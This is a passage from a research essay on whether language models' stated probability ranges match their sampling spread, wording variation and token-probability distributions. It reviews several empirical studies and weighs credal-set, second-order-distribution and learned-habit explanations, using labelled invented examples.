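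*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes sources of variation that shrink with averaging from those that don't. Averaging over more wordings and runs reduces the variation they cause, but if every run uses the same model and temperature, adding runs won't show how much those choices affect the result. The paper also allows the effect of wording to vary by item. Testing many claims would show, for example, whether one wording raises every estimate by 5 points, which suggests a general response to that wording, or raises only the estimate for the bridge, which suggests that the model has interpreted that question differently.

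The share due to wording also depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variation in models' ideas among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling explained 11 percent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4 percent and repeated sampling 34 percent. A share found for one kind of output, such as correct answers, may therefore not apply to stated probabilities.

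### Rewordings that change the question

The spread across wordings is a useful measure only if every version of the question is about the same probability. Small changes in wording can alter the claim or add evidence, as in these versions of the bridge question.

| Change to the question | Effect on the question | Should the estimate change? |
|---|---|---|
| "How likely is it" becomes "What is the probability" | None | No |
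| "Before 2041" becomes "before 2042" | Allows another year | Yes, upwards if at all |
| "Carry road traffic" becomes "be complete" | A complete bridge might not be open to cars | Yes, upwards if at all |
| "The bridge" becomes "the long-delayed bridge" | Adds a hint about the project's history | Perhaps, if the model had not already considered it |
| "Answer as a cautious engineer" comes first | Asks for another person's judgement | Perhaps |

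A model that gives different estimates in the second and third rows may be reasoning well, so counting those differences as uncertainty about one claim would exaggerate the wording spread. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires all wordings to measure the same thing. They should share the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A test that asks for a percentage in one prompt and a number from 0 to 1 in another mixes the effects of wording and format.

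*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a strict procedure to keep paraphrases from changing a question's meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each test question, and software removed those that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. A second model checked whether the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. When people compared about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, they agreed that the questions matched in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

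Even a few faulty paraphrases could matter for probabilities, because one that changes a deadline might move an estimate by 20 percentage points. Such a paraphrase would also be hard to detect from the answers alone. A researcher could repeat the checks with people who know the subject, or compare wordings of a question whose probability is known, such as a draw from an urn, where any difference between estimates must come from the model.

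The opposite problem is testing only wordings that are too similar. If every version asks how likely the bridge is to open in time, the answers may all be biased towards "yes", and the spread between them won't reveal it. Also asking how likely it is not to open in time would reveal the bias.

### Robust averages and unstable answers

Prophet Arena, a test of forecasting by language models, provides some of the best evidence that wording matters little. Its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compared their usual prompt with a shorter version, a longer version and one that another model had rewritten, using 100 events. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or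 0, so lower scores are better.

Each of the five models scored similarly with all four prompts. GPT-5's scores ranged from 0.159 to 0.165 and Grok 4's from 0.176 to 0.186. Yang, Mahns and colleagues concluded that the models were robust to changes in the prompt.

However, an average score can stay the same when individual estimates change. Suppose a model gives 60 percent to two claims, one true and one false, and rewording the prompt lowers both estimates to 40 percent. The Brier score is 0.26 with either wording.

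The published scores do allow a rough estimate of how much individual forecasts moved, because Yang, Mahns and colleagues also scored the average of the four forecasts for each question. With $p_w$ for the forecast from wording $w$, $\bar p$ for the average and $o$ for the outcome,

$$\frac14\sum_{w}(p_w-o)^2-(\bar p-o)^2=\frac14\sum_w(p_w-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the improvement in the Brier score from averaging, and the right side is the variance between wordings. The outcome cancels out, so the spread can be calculated from the improvement alone. The table shows the square root of this variance, which is a typical standard deviation across questions.

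| Model | Mean Brier score of the four wordings | Brier score of the averaged forecast | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.1800 | 0.177 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1678 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1715 | 0.170 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1615 | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.1955 | 0.192 | 0.06 |

Rounding in the published scores makes each standard deviation uncertain by up to about 2 points. The standard deviations also include chance variation between runs, so the effect of wording alone is probably smaller. They are close to the run-to-run figure of 0.04 for AuditForecast, so these rewordings may have added little variation, although the two tests used different models and questions.

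The set-up may also have made the forecasts unusually stable. Prophet Arena normally gives models news summaries and the current market prices. A model given a price of 74 cents for a contract that pays a dollar has an obvious number to start from, however the prompt is worded. The rewritten prompts also kept the key instructions and the required format. The result is good evidence that the length and style of instructions matter little in this setting, but weaker evidence that they matter little for a bare question such as the one about the bridge.

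Reversing the question had a more systematic effect. When Yang, Mahns and colleagues also asked for the probability of "no" and combined the two answers, calibration improved in four of the five models, meaning that the stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. They took this as support for the view that models tend to be overconfident in "yes".

They also tried asking for a yes-or-no answer ten times and using the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This gave Brier scores from 0.231 to 0.267, about the same as the 0.25 from answering "50 percent" to every question. The share of "yes" answers was a poor substitute for written estimates here, even when the prompt included news and market prices.

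Faghih and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They tested 13 models on questions about facts and mathematics, having each model choose the most probable token at each step to remove most chance variation. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings on up to 23 percent of questions. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, using the most common grade changed accuracy by only 0.5 points but changed the grade on 16 percent of the questions.

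These findings can both be right. Faghih and colleagues measured answers, and an answer can flip after a very small change in probability. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and always chooses the likelier one, its answers won't show the near-tie until a rewording shifts 2 points of probability from the first to the second. Written probabilities could therefore have a spread of only about 5 points across wordings even when many answers change. To test this, a researcher would have to ask for a probability with Faghih and colleagues' checked paraphrases and run each one several times.

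Different models, or different procedures with the same model, can disagree by more than one model's answers vary across repeated runs or reworded prompts. In Huang and colleagues' travel experiment, Llama models of different sizes differed more from one another than one model did when the prompt changed the traveller's circumstances. In an example from Cao and colleagues, four forecasting systems put the chance that Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026 at 19, 43, 45 and 75 percent. The two lowest estimates came from systems that both used GPT-5.4. The example may not be typical, because Cao and colleagues chose it to illustrate the advantages of their own system, which gave the lowest estimate and was closest to the outcome. But when systems disagree this much, a range made by pooling several models or systems, as Yang, Muandet and colleagues allow, may be a poor measure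 of how uncertain any one of them is.

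## How well stated ranges match the other measurements

Whether a stated range matches a model's sampling spread depends on how researchers compare the two. Kim and Kang note that earlier studies disagreed on whether written confidence or token probability is the better signal. They show that the result can change with the method of comparison, even when the model's answers stay the same. There are more ways to compare ranges than single numbers, because two ranges can be centered on the same value but differ in width.

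### Criteria for a match

A fair comparison checks the location, width and overlap of the two intervals for one claim at a time. Overlap here means the length the intervals share divided by the total length they cover together. It runs from 0 for separate intervals to 1 for identical ones. The table compares the stated range for the bridge, 30 to 60 percent, with the imaginary model's other results.

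| Measurement | Interval | Distance between midpoints | Width divided by stated width | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling spread (middle 90 percent of the estimates) | 35 to 50 | 2.5 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wording spread (lowest to highest median) | 35 to 55 | 0 points | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Number distribution (middle 90 percent) | 35 to 50 | 2.5 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The comparison needs to check both whether the stated range contains the other interval and whether the two have similar widths. Containment alone is too easy to satisfy, because "0 to 100 percent" contains every interval. If only width counted, "10 to 30 percent" would match estimates between 70 and 90.

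The researcher also has to choose a quantile level before seeing the results. The answer "30 to 60 percent" has no level unless the prompt asks for one. If a model's estimates are roughly normal, a 30-point range covers the middle 50 percent of them when the standard deviation is 22 points, the middle 90 percent when it is 9, and the middle 99 percent when it is 6. Someone who picked the level afterwards could make the stated range match almost any spread. The researcher has to fix the number of runs in advance too, because the gap between the lowest and highest estimates grows with it. A temperature of 1 is a natural choice because sampling then follows the model's own token probabilities.

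Noise in two measurements lowers the correlation between them, even when the underlying quantities are perfectly related. Suppose stated widths from two separate runs correlate at 0.6 across claims, and two separate estimates of the sampling spread correlate at 0.5. The highest expected correlation between width and spread is then $\sqrt{0.6\times0.5}$, or about 0.55. A comparison also needs a lower benchmark, because a model that favours the same round numbers everywhere will produce some overlap by chance. Pairing each stated range with the spread for a different claim gives an estimate of that overlap.

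### Probabilities near 0 and 1

The main confound is that both kinds of interval tend to shrink near 0 and 100 percent, where there is less room for them. For example, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), gpt-6.1-sol read about a keen hiker who lists every bird species he sees, and judged how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent. Their standard deviation is only 1.3 points, but the odds at the highest estimate are about ten times those at the lowest. Centred on 50 percent, a range with the same tenfold difference in odds would run from 24 to 76 percent.

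Stated widths and sampling spreads can therefore correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. In the table's invented example, half the claims have probabilities near 3 percent and half near 50 percent. The figures after "±" are standard deviations across claims.

| | Claims near 3 percent | Claims near 50 percent | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated width, in points | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 8 | 17 ± 14 |
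| Standard deviation of repeated estimates, in points | 1 ± 0.5 | 5 ± 2 | 3 ± 2.5 |
| Correlation between the two | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

Within each half, a wider stated range says nothing about how much the estimates vary. Across all the claims, the correlation is 0.74.

Real sets of questions often contain many extreme probabilities. In Jhang's experiments on single and multiple estimates for everyday scenarios, 14 to 42 percent of single estimates were 5 percent or lower, or 95 percent or higher, across the seven set-ups run locally or through command-line tools.

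The confound may also affect a result that seems to favour the written spread. In five of those seven set-ups, the spread of five weighted estimates narrowed by 10 to 18 percent after the prompt gave the model a relevant fact. When the prompt presented the same fact as something "someone said", the spread was 6 to 11 percent wider than when it stated the fact outright. Jhang points out that real uncertainty should behave this way. But a stated fact usually moved the probability further than hearsay did, so it may have left more estimates near 0 or 100 percent. Comparing only cases that ended at similar probabilities would show how much of the pattern remains.

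Another remedy is to measure widths in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. This can overcorrect because models round to whole percentages. Moving from 1 to 2 percent doubles the odds, while moving from 50 to 51 percent raises them by only 4 percent, so rounding would look like large uncertainty near 0. Comparing claims within narrow bands of probability is safer.

### Stated and token-based intervals for quantities

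*LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025) compares the intervals a model states with intervals built from its token probabilities. Its test, FermiEval, consists of rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model answers with the exponent of a power of ten, so 13 means $10^{13}$. The paper covers small models of that time, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, their stated 99 percent intervals contained the true answer only about 65 percent of the time.

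The researchers built each token-based interval from the probabilities of the whole numbers that the model could write. Starting with the most probable, they selected numbers until their combined probability passed the target level, then used the lowest and highest selected numbers as the ends of the interval. Only GPT-4o-mini's service returned enough token probabilities for this. The table shows how often each kind of interval contained the true answer, and its Winkler score. The score penalises wide intervals and misses, so lower is better.

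| Requested level | Stated interval contains the answer | Token-based interval contains the answer | Winkler score, stated | Winkler score, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 63 percent | 85 percent | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95 percent | 59 percent | 89 percent | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99 percent | 64 percent | 90 percent | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The stated intervals hardly responded to the requested level. Coverage fell from 63 percent at the 90 percent level to 59 percent at the 95 percent level, although a 95 percent interval should include everything in the 90 percent interval. Chance could explain this drop, because with 500 test questions each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 points. It is harder to explain by chance why coverage was only one point higher at the 99 percent level than at the 90 percent level. This is evidence against reading the model's stated ranges as quantiles,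 at least at these high levels.

The token-based intervals contained the true answer 22 to 30 percentage points more often, but their Winkler score was worse at the 90 percent level. So they must have been wider on average, or missed by more when they missed. One possible reason is that a single unlikely number far from the others stretches the whole interval. *LLMs are Overconfident* acknowledges that the intervals' width also depends on temperature.

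GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals therefore did not match its token-based ones. The stated intervals were probably too narrow, whereas in the imaginary bridge example the stated range is twice as wide as the token-based interval. Coverage doesn't measure how closely the intervals agreed on individual questions, and the result may not apply to ranges for the probability that a claim is true.

The researchers could largely correct the stated intervals by widening them with a margin learned from 500 other questions with known answers. Nobody can learn such a margin for the bridge, because the right probability never becomes known.

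### The slice hypothesis

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes that coverage stops rising because each answer draws on only a slice of the full distribution that the model could infer from the information it has. In each run, the model uses a randomly placed slice that holds a share $\beta$ of the probability, and treats this slice as the whole distribution. A 99 percent interval computed correctly from the slice therefore holds $0.99\beta$ of the full distribution's probability.

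If $F$ is accurate, coverage cannot exceed $\beta$, whatever level the user requests. With $\beta=0.65$, the intervals should contain the true answer about 59, 62 and 64 percent of the time at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63, 59 and 64 percent roughly match these.

The hypothesis also predicts that when a user asks for the same interval many times, both ends should shift together as the slice moves. Suppose the imaginary model's second-order distribution for the bridge is spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent, and each slice holds half of it. A 90 percent interval should run from 23 to 77 percent, but the model would answer "25 to 52 percent" in one run and "45 to 72 percent" in another, always with a width of 27 points.

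The repeated answers nevertheless contain enough information to recover the correct interval. For an interval that leaves out a share $\alpha$ of the probability, half at each end, the lower end lies at the quantile $I+\beta\alpha/2$, where $I$ is the starting point of the slice, drawn evenly between 0 and $1-\beta$. Over many runs, the $\alpha/2$ quantile of these lower ends lies at

$$(1-\beta)\frac{\alpha}{2}+\beta\frac{\alpha}{2}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

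of the full distribution, which is where the lower end belongs. The same holds at the top, and the researcher doesn't need to know $\beta$. For the bridge, the lowest 5 percent of the lower ends would fall below 23 percent, and the highest 5 percent of the upper ends above 77.

If the hypothesis is right, the narrower a model's stated intervals are, the more they would vary between runs. A model that uses the whole distribution would give the same wide interval every time, while one that uses only a very small part of it each time would give very narrow intervals scattered across the distribution, almost like separate samples from it. Neither the width of one interval nor the variation between intervals would alone measure the full uncertainty.

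Low coverage alone doesn't confirm the slice hypothesis, because a model that always gave the same narrow interval around its best guess would also miss many true answers. Repeating the request would distinguish the two explanations, since only the slice hypothesis predicts that the interval will move between responses.

### Describing the distribution of answers

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give to a factual question. A good description might read "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille". To score a description, they sampled 50 answers from the model and hid one word at a time in further answers. A second model predicted each hidden word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. By this measure, called SelfReflect, the closer the two predictions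 are, the better the description.

The table gives scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the 16 models in the main test. Lower scores are better. The baseline is the model's ordinary answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Description without samples | Description after written reasoning | Description after seeing 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
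| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For these three models, the requested description was less faithful than the ordinary answer, which mentions no alternatives. Four models trained to reason also did worse than their baselines. The models couldn't reliably predict what their answers would contain, but they could summarise answers they were shown. When Kirchhof and colleagues first showed them 20 of their own answers, 15 of the 16 main models and all four reasoning models beat the baseline. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions.

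The ordinary answer is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on half the questions. On 36 percent of all questions, it described several possibilities after reasoning, even though its samples all gave the same answer. Asking for possibilities seems to have led the model to list them whether or not it would have given those answers. Asking for a probability range could have the same effect, because the prompt implies that there is a range to report.

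Hedging words are also only loosely related to sampled answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, such as "I think", they measured how often, on average, newly sampled answers did not contradict the sentences containing it. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages across hedges was only 8 to 29 percent of their mean.

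Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A hedge may therefore show that a model's answers vary without showing by how much.

In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) collected stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated answers for the same items. GPT-4o-mini rated 96,800 journal articles on a four-point quality scale, five times each. In one condition it wrote a percentage for each of the four scores. In another it gave a single score, and the researchers read the token probabilities of the alternatives.

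The token probabilities reflected the model's scores reasonably well. Averages weighted by token probability also tracked the quality of the authors' departments slightly better than ordinary scores did, while averages weighted by the written percentages tracked it substantially worse. This difference shows that the written percentages didn't simply reproduce the token probabilities. These are probabilities of quality scores, so the study doesn't show how a stated range for a claim would compare with the other measurements.

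### Five estimates in one answer

Five weighted estimates in one answer more closely resemble a stated range for a claim's probability. Jhang reports the spread of those estimates and the difference between two separate calls with the same prompt. The last column of the table converts that difference into a standard deviation by dividing it by 1.13. This assumes the estimates are roughly normal, in which case two draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

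| Model | Standard deviation of five estimates in one answer | Average difference between two single estimates | Implied standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1 points | 9.6 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.3 points | 7.7 points | 6.8 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 7.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |

The written spread was two to four times the spread between runs. Temperature explains only part of the gap for the two small models, which ran at 0.6. If their estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a temperature of 1 would raise the standard deviation between runs by about 29 percent, to 11 points for Qwen3-8B and 9 for OLMo-2-7B. Jhang repeated only 20 of the scenarios, so these figures are rough. They are also averages, so they do not show whether separate estimates differed most in the scenarios with the widest written spread.

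Removing the weights from the request changed the written spread much more consistently than it changed token entropy. In a test with two other models, the spread fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 for GPT-4.1-mini. The entropy of the first number token barely changed for GPT-4o-mini (1.26 to 1.22 bits) and rose for GPT-4.1-mini (0.72 to 1.08). That rise may not be reliable, because GPT-4.1-mini often drafted its numbers and then copied them, and excluding the copies left only 25 of its 150 weighted answers.

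Entropy and spread could also diverge because entropy does not depend on how far apart the numbers are. An even choice between 40 and 45 percent has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even choice between 10 and 90 percent. A comparison with a stated range should therefore use the standard deviation or quantiles of the number distribution.

Asking for weights also reduced accuracy in the November 2026 study of multiple estimates, which used problems with a known correct probability, including applications of Bayes' rule. Jhang asked for several estimates with or without weights. Asking for weights raised the average error on the Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points. On problems that described the same facts in different terms, it raised the error by 2.05 points and the gap between the estimates for the two descriptions by 3.88 points. Once the model had written its estimates and weights,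 using the weights in the average instead of ignoring them changed the results by less than 0.07 points.

The extra error therefore came from the estimates the model wrote when asked for weights. Asking for a range may change a model's estimates in the same way. If the midpoint of a stated range differs from the average point estimate, a researcher should first check whether the format alone caused the difference, for example by asking for a range and a point estimate on claims with known probabilities.

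### Whether a model could know its own spread

A model can't state a range that matches its sampling spread at every temperature. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the setting doesn't affect what the model computes before it writes the first token. The imaginary model's number distribution has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points at a temperature of 1 and 2.9 at 0.5, and any range it wrote could match at most one of these spreads. A model might be able to report its spread at a fixed temperature, because the probes that Piskorz and colleagues trained could predict that spread from internal activations.

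Models can sometimes guess their sampling temperature from their own writing. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which led to the answer. The examples illustrate their definition of introspection and don't measure how often models guess correctly.

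Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

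Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare the elephant test to showing someone their thermometer reading and asking whether they have a fever, which the person could answer correctly without any special access to their own body.

A similar test for stated ranges would have a second model predict the first model's sampling spread from the same question. If it predicted the spread as well as the first model's stated range does, that range would reflect general knowledge about which questions are hard. The choice of second model matters because different training data alone may make a model better at predicting itself, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out.

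Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states. Comșa and Shanahan cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained for the purpose predicted their own behaviour better than that of other models, although the effect was small and held only for short tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes locate a change researchers have made to their activations, but this is a different skill from reporting the spread of a distribution.

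A more practical route is for the model to sample its own answers. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that it could generate several answers hidden from the user, compare them and report how much they differ. The model would need a tool that starts a fresh run for each estimate at the temperature the user has set, and writing five estimates in one answer wouldn't be enough. The results with 20 samples suggest that the model could then state an accurate range for its sampling spread. This wouldn't be introspection by the stricter definition, because anyone else could run the same prompt and calculate the range.

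### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have taken all four measurements on the same claims. The closest ones each leave something out.

| Study | Measurements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Muandet and colleagues | Stated ranges and repeated estimates | Number distribution, wording spread, comparison of widths question by question |
| Jhang | Five weighted estimates in one answer, repeated calls, token entropy | Stated ranges, wording spread, token entropy for the models with repeated calls |
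| *LLMs are Overconfident* | Stated and token-based intervals | Probabilities of claims, wording spread |
| Thelwall and Yang | Stated percentages, token probabilities, repeated scores | Probabilities of claims, stated ranges, wording spread |

The missing experiment needs an open model that can answer without writing out its reasoning, so that researchers can read its probability distribution over numbers. For each claim, they could ask for a 90 percent range twenty times, and then ask for a point estimate twenty times in each of ten checked wordings, all at a temperature of 1. With 200 claims, that makes 44,000 short answers, not far above the 32,184 calls that Jhang planned for the November study.

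The claims should fall into a few narrow bands of probability, so that the confound near 0 and 1 can't produce the result. Some should be about draws from urns, where researchers can keep the central estimate at 50 percent and vary only how much the model knows about the contents. If the stated range tracks the spread, the two widths should correlate within each band, and more strongly than when researchers pair ranges and spreads from different claims. Repeating the experiment with reasoning turned on would show whether the stated range follows the variation between reasoning traces, which a single distribution over number tokens leaves out.

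## What a match or a mismatch would show

Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment and a model's stated ranges matched its sampling spread on claim after claim. It would be tempting to conclude that the model has credal sets, because a range of 30 to 60 percent and estimates scattered from 30 to 60 percent both look like signs of a belief with no exact value. That argument needs three premises:

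1. The stated range reports an inner state, which is the model's degree of belief in the claim.
2. The same state produces the variation in the model's repeated point estimates.
3. A credal set explains the range and the variation better than the alternatives do.

The main alternatives are a precise credence with response noise, a second-order distribution, and habits learned from text with no credence behind them.

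### Whether the range reports a belief

If the model has a precise credence of 0.44 in the claim about the Messina bridge, "30 to 60 percent" can only be a rough report of it. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes someone given five seconds to say how likely it is that 1,000 fair coin tosses will produce 425 heads. Even someone who knows the formula will probably say something like "less than 1 percent". Lyon adds that people can also have an indeterminate credence and know it imperfectly, so a single range may have both causes.

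If the model has a second-order distribution, its stated range could be a pair of quantiles from that distribution. If it has a credal set, the range could be the set's bounds. If it has only learned habits, the premise is false, and the range reflects how people write about large building projects.

The evidence for the premise is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' letter puzzle, stated ranges narrowed as the model saw more examples, so they seem to reflect something the model has inferred about the task. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank expressions of probability in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. Models that answered consistently weren't reliably closer to human usage. This suggests that models can learn words for uncertainty from text without learning exactly what people mean by them.

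A range could also describe the model's answers accurately without reporting a belief. Kirchhof and colleagues define an ideal summary of a model's answers as one that carries exactly as much information about the model's next answer as the earlier answers do. A model could come close to this by learning to predict its own output. Its ranges would then match its sampling spread because they describe that spread, whatever caused it.

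### Whether one state produces both

The premise that the stated range and the sampling spread share a cause fails most clearly when a model has a precise credence but noisy responses. The credence then sets the centre of the estimates, and the noise largely sets their spread. If the stated range is as wide as that spread, the match is a coincidence, unless the model has somehow learned how noisy its answers are.

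A model's stated range can match its sampling spread because both come from learned habits rather than from a belief. Suppose some of the articles a model learned from put the bridge's chances at 35 percent and others at 55, while summaries of the debate gave a range. The model might then give varied estimates when sampled and state a wide range, copying the writers' disagreement in both cases. For a claim on which writers agree, both the spread and the range would be narrow. The two widths would therefore match across many claims, even though the model had no opinion on any of them.

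Changing the evidence is a better test than comparing different claims, because it keeps the topic the same. In the letter puzzle, as more examples were added, the gap between the lowest and highest repeated estimates followed the same pattern as the stated ranges. This is the best evidence so far that one state underlies both, but that state could be a set or a distribution.

### Four hypotheses and their predictions

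The table compares the hypotheses for a single claim, with the number of runs and the temperature fixed in advance.

| Hypothesis | Wide range, wide spread | Wide range, narrow spread | Narrow range, wide spread | Narrow range, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise credence with response noise | Possible if the model hedges or knows its answers are noisy | Possible if the model hedges | Expected if there is a lot of noise | Expected if there is little noise |
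| Second-order distribution | Expected if the model draws each estimate from a wide distribution | Expected if the model gives the average every time | Requires noise or a poor report | Expected if the distribution is narrow |
| Credal set | Expected if the model picks arbitrarily from a wide set | Expected if the model picks by a fixed rule | Requires noise or a poor report | Expected if the set is narrow |
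| Learned text habits | Expected if writers disagree and hedge | Expected if writers hedge but favour one number | Expected if writers disagree but sound sure | Expected if writers agree and sound sure |

The rows for a second-order distribution and a credal set are almost the same. In both, a wide stated range can occur with a wide or a narrow sampling spread, depending on how the model turns its state into one number. Learned habits can produce any of the four results, so the learned-habits hypothesis is hard to refute with these measurements, and any one result gives it little support.

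Bayes' rule shows why a match may not help to choose between a set and a distribution:

$$\frac{P(\text{set}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{distribution}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{set})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{distribution})}\times\frac{P(\text{set})}{P(\text{distribution})}.$$

If a match is equally likely under both hypotheses, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds between them don't change. The next table applies this to invented figures for a researcher who initially gives all four hypotheses the same probability.

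| Hypothesis | Probability before the experiment | Chance of a match if the hypothesis is true | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise credence with response noise | 25 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 31 percent |
| Second-order distribution | 25 percent | 40 percent | 38 percent | 20 percent |
| Credal set | 25 percent | 40 percent | 38 percent | 20 percent |
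| Learned text habits | 25 percent | 15 percent | 14 percent | 29 percent |

A match is evidence for a credal set in that it raises the probability of one from 25 to 38 percent, but it raises the probability of a second-order distribution just as much. A mismatch lowers both probabilities only slightly, because both hypotheses allowed for one.

More detailed agreement could favour a second-order distribution. Suppose the model gives five weighted estimates in one answer, and its separate estimates over several hundred runs occur in the same proportions as those weights. The weights in a second-order distribution could explain both results. A credal set has no weights, so the proportions would need another explanation, such as a preference for certain numbers. Self-prediction or learned habits could also produce the match.

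### A model that always answers 45 percent

A narrow spread doesn't rule out a credal set. If the imaginary model's set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and the prompt requires a single percentage, the set doesn't determine which value the model gives, so the answer depends on some other rule or on chance. A model that always takes the midpoint will write "45%" in all twenty runs.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, allows for a similar case with bets. Someone with an imprecise credence might decide, for no particular reason, to accept every bet that their evidence and preferences leave open, and their behaviour would then be perfectly stable. A strong preference for one round number, or a low sampling temperature, could give a language model such a rule.

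Elga objects to the midpoint rule as a guide to action because someone who always acts on the midpoint gains nothing from having an imprecise credence. The objection is weaker when the rule applies only to requests for a single number, since the model might still give a range or leave two options unranked when the prompt allows it.

A model with a second-order distribution could also produce a narrow spread. The distribution's average is one number, so a model that correctly reported an average of 45% would write "45%" every time, however wide the distribution was. Under either hypothesis, explaining a wide spread requires an additional assumption about how the model chooses its answer.

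When a model states a wide range but its sampled estimates vary little, the range may be the better measure. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models can settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and then answer consistently, which makes them look certain when researchers measure only how much their answers vary. It also reports that some models' written confidence reflects this ambiguity better. If a model always took "carry road traffic" to mean a full public opening, its estimates might hardly vary, while its stated range might also allow for a partial opening.

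### The exact probabilities behind the answers

Exact token probabilities don't rule out a language model having a credal set. The software uses those probabilities to draw each answer, but the process that generates an answer is distinct from the belief that the answer expresses. For example, a person with no exact credence about the bridge might toss a fair coin to choose between answering "40%" and "50%". Each answer would then have a probability of exactly 0.5 because of the coin, even though the person would still have no exact credence about the bridge.

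A short program with no information about bridges could reproduce the imaginary model's number distribution by writing "45" with probability 0.46, "40" with probability 0.24 and so on. Exact probabilities over outputs therefore don't show that a system has an exact credence, or any credence.

It is also unclear which credence the distribution would prove. The five main numbers in the imaginary model's distribution average 43.6 at a temperature of 1 and 44.2 at a temperature of 0.5, and the most likely number is 45. Someone who wants to read a precise credence from the distribution has to say which of these three values is the credence, and why.

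Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the distinction formally. They write $c$ for the model's credence that an answer is correct and $g$ for the probability that the model generates that answer. Variation in $c$ across possible answers reflects uncertainty about the world, while $g$ describes the random process of writing. The two are equal only under an extra assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness:

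$$g(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=c(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}).$$

Matta and colleagues point out that research on repeated answers usually relies on this assumption without stating it. The assumption also rules out a credal set before any measurement, because $g$ is a single probability function, so the result can't be evidence against a credal set. Their assumption concerns answers such as "yes" and "no", so applying it to written percentages would require a further assumption about how a model turns its credence into a number.

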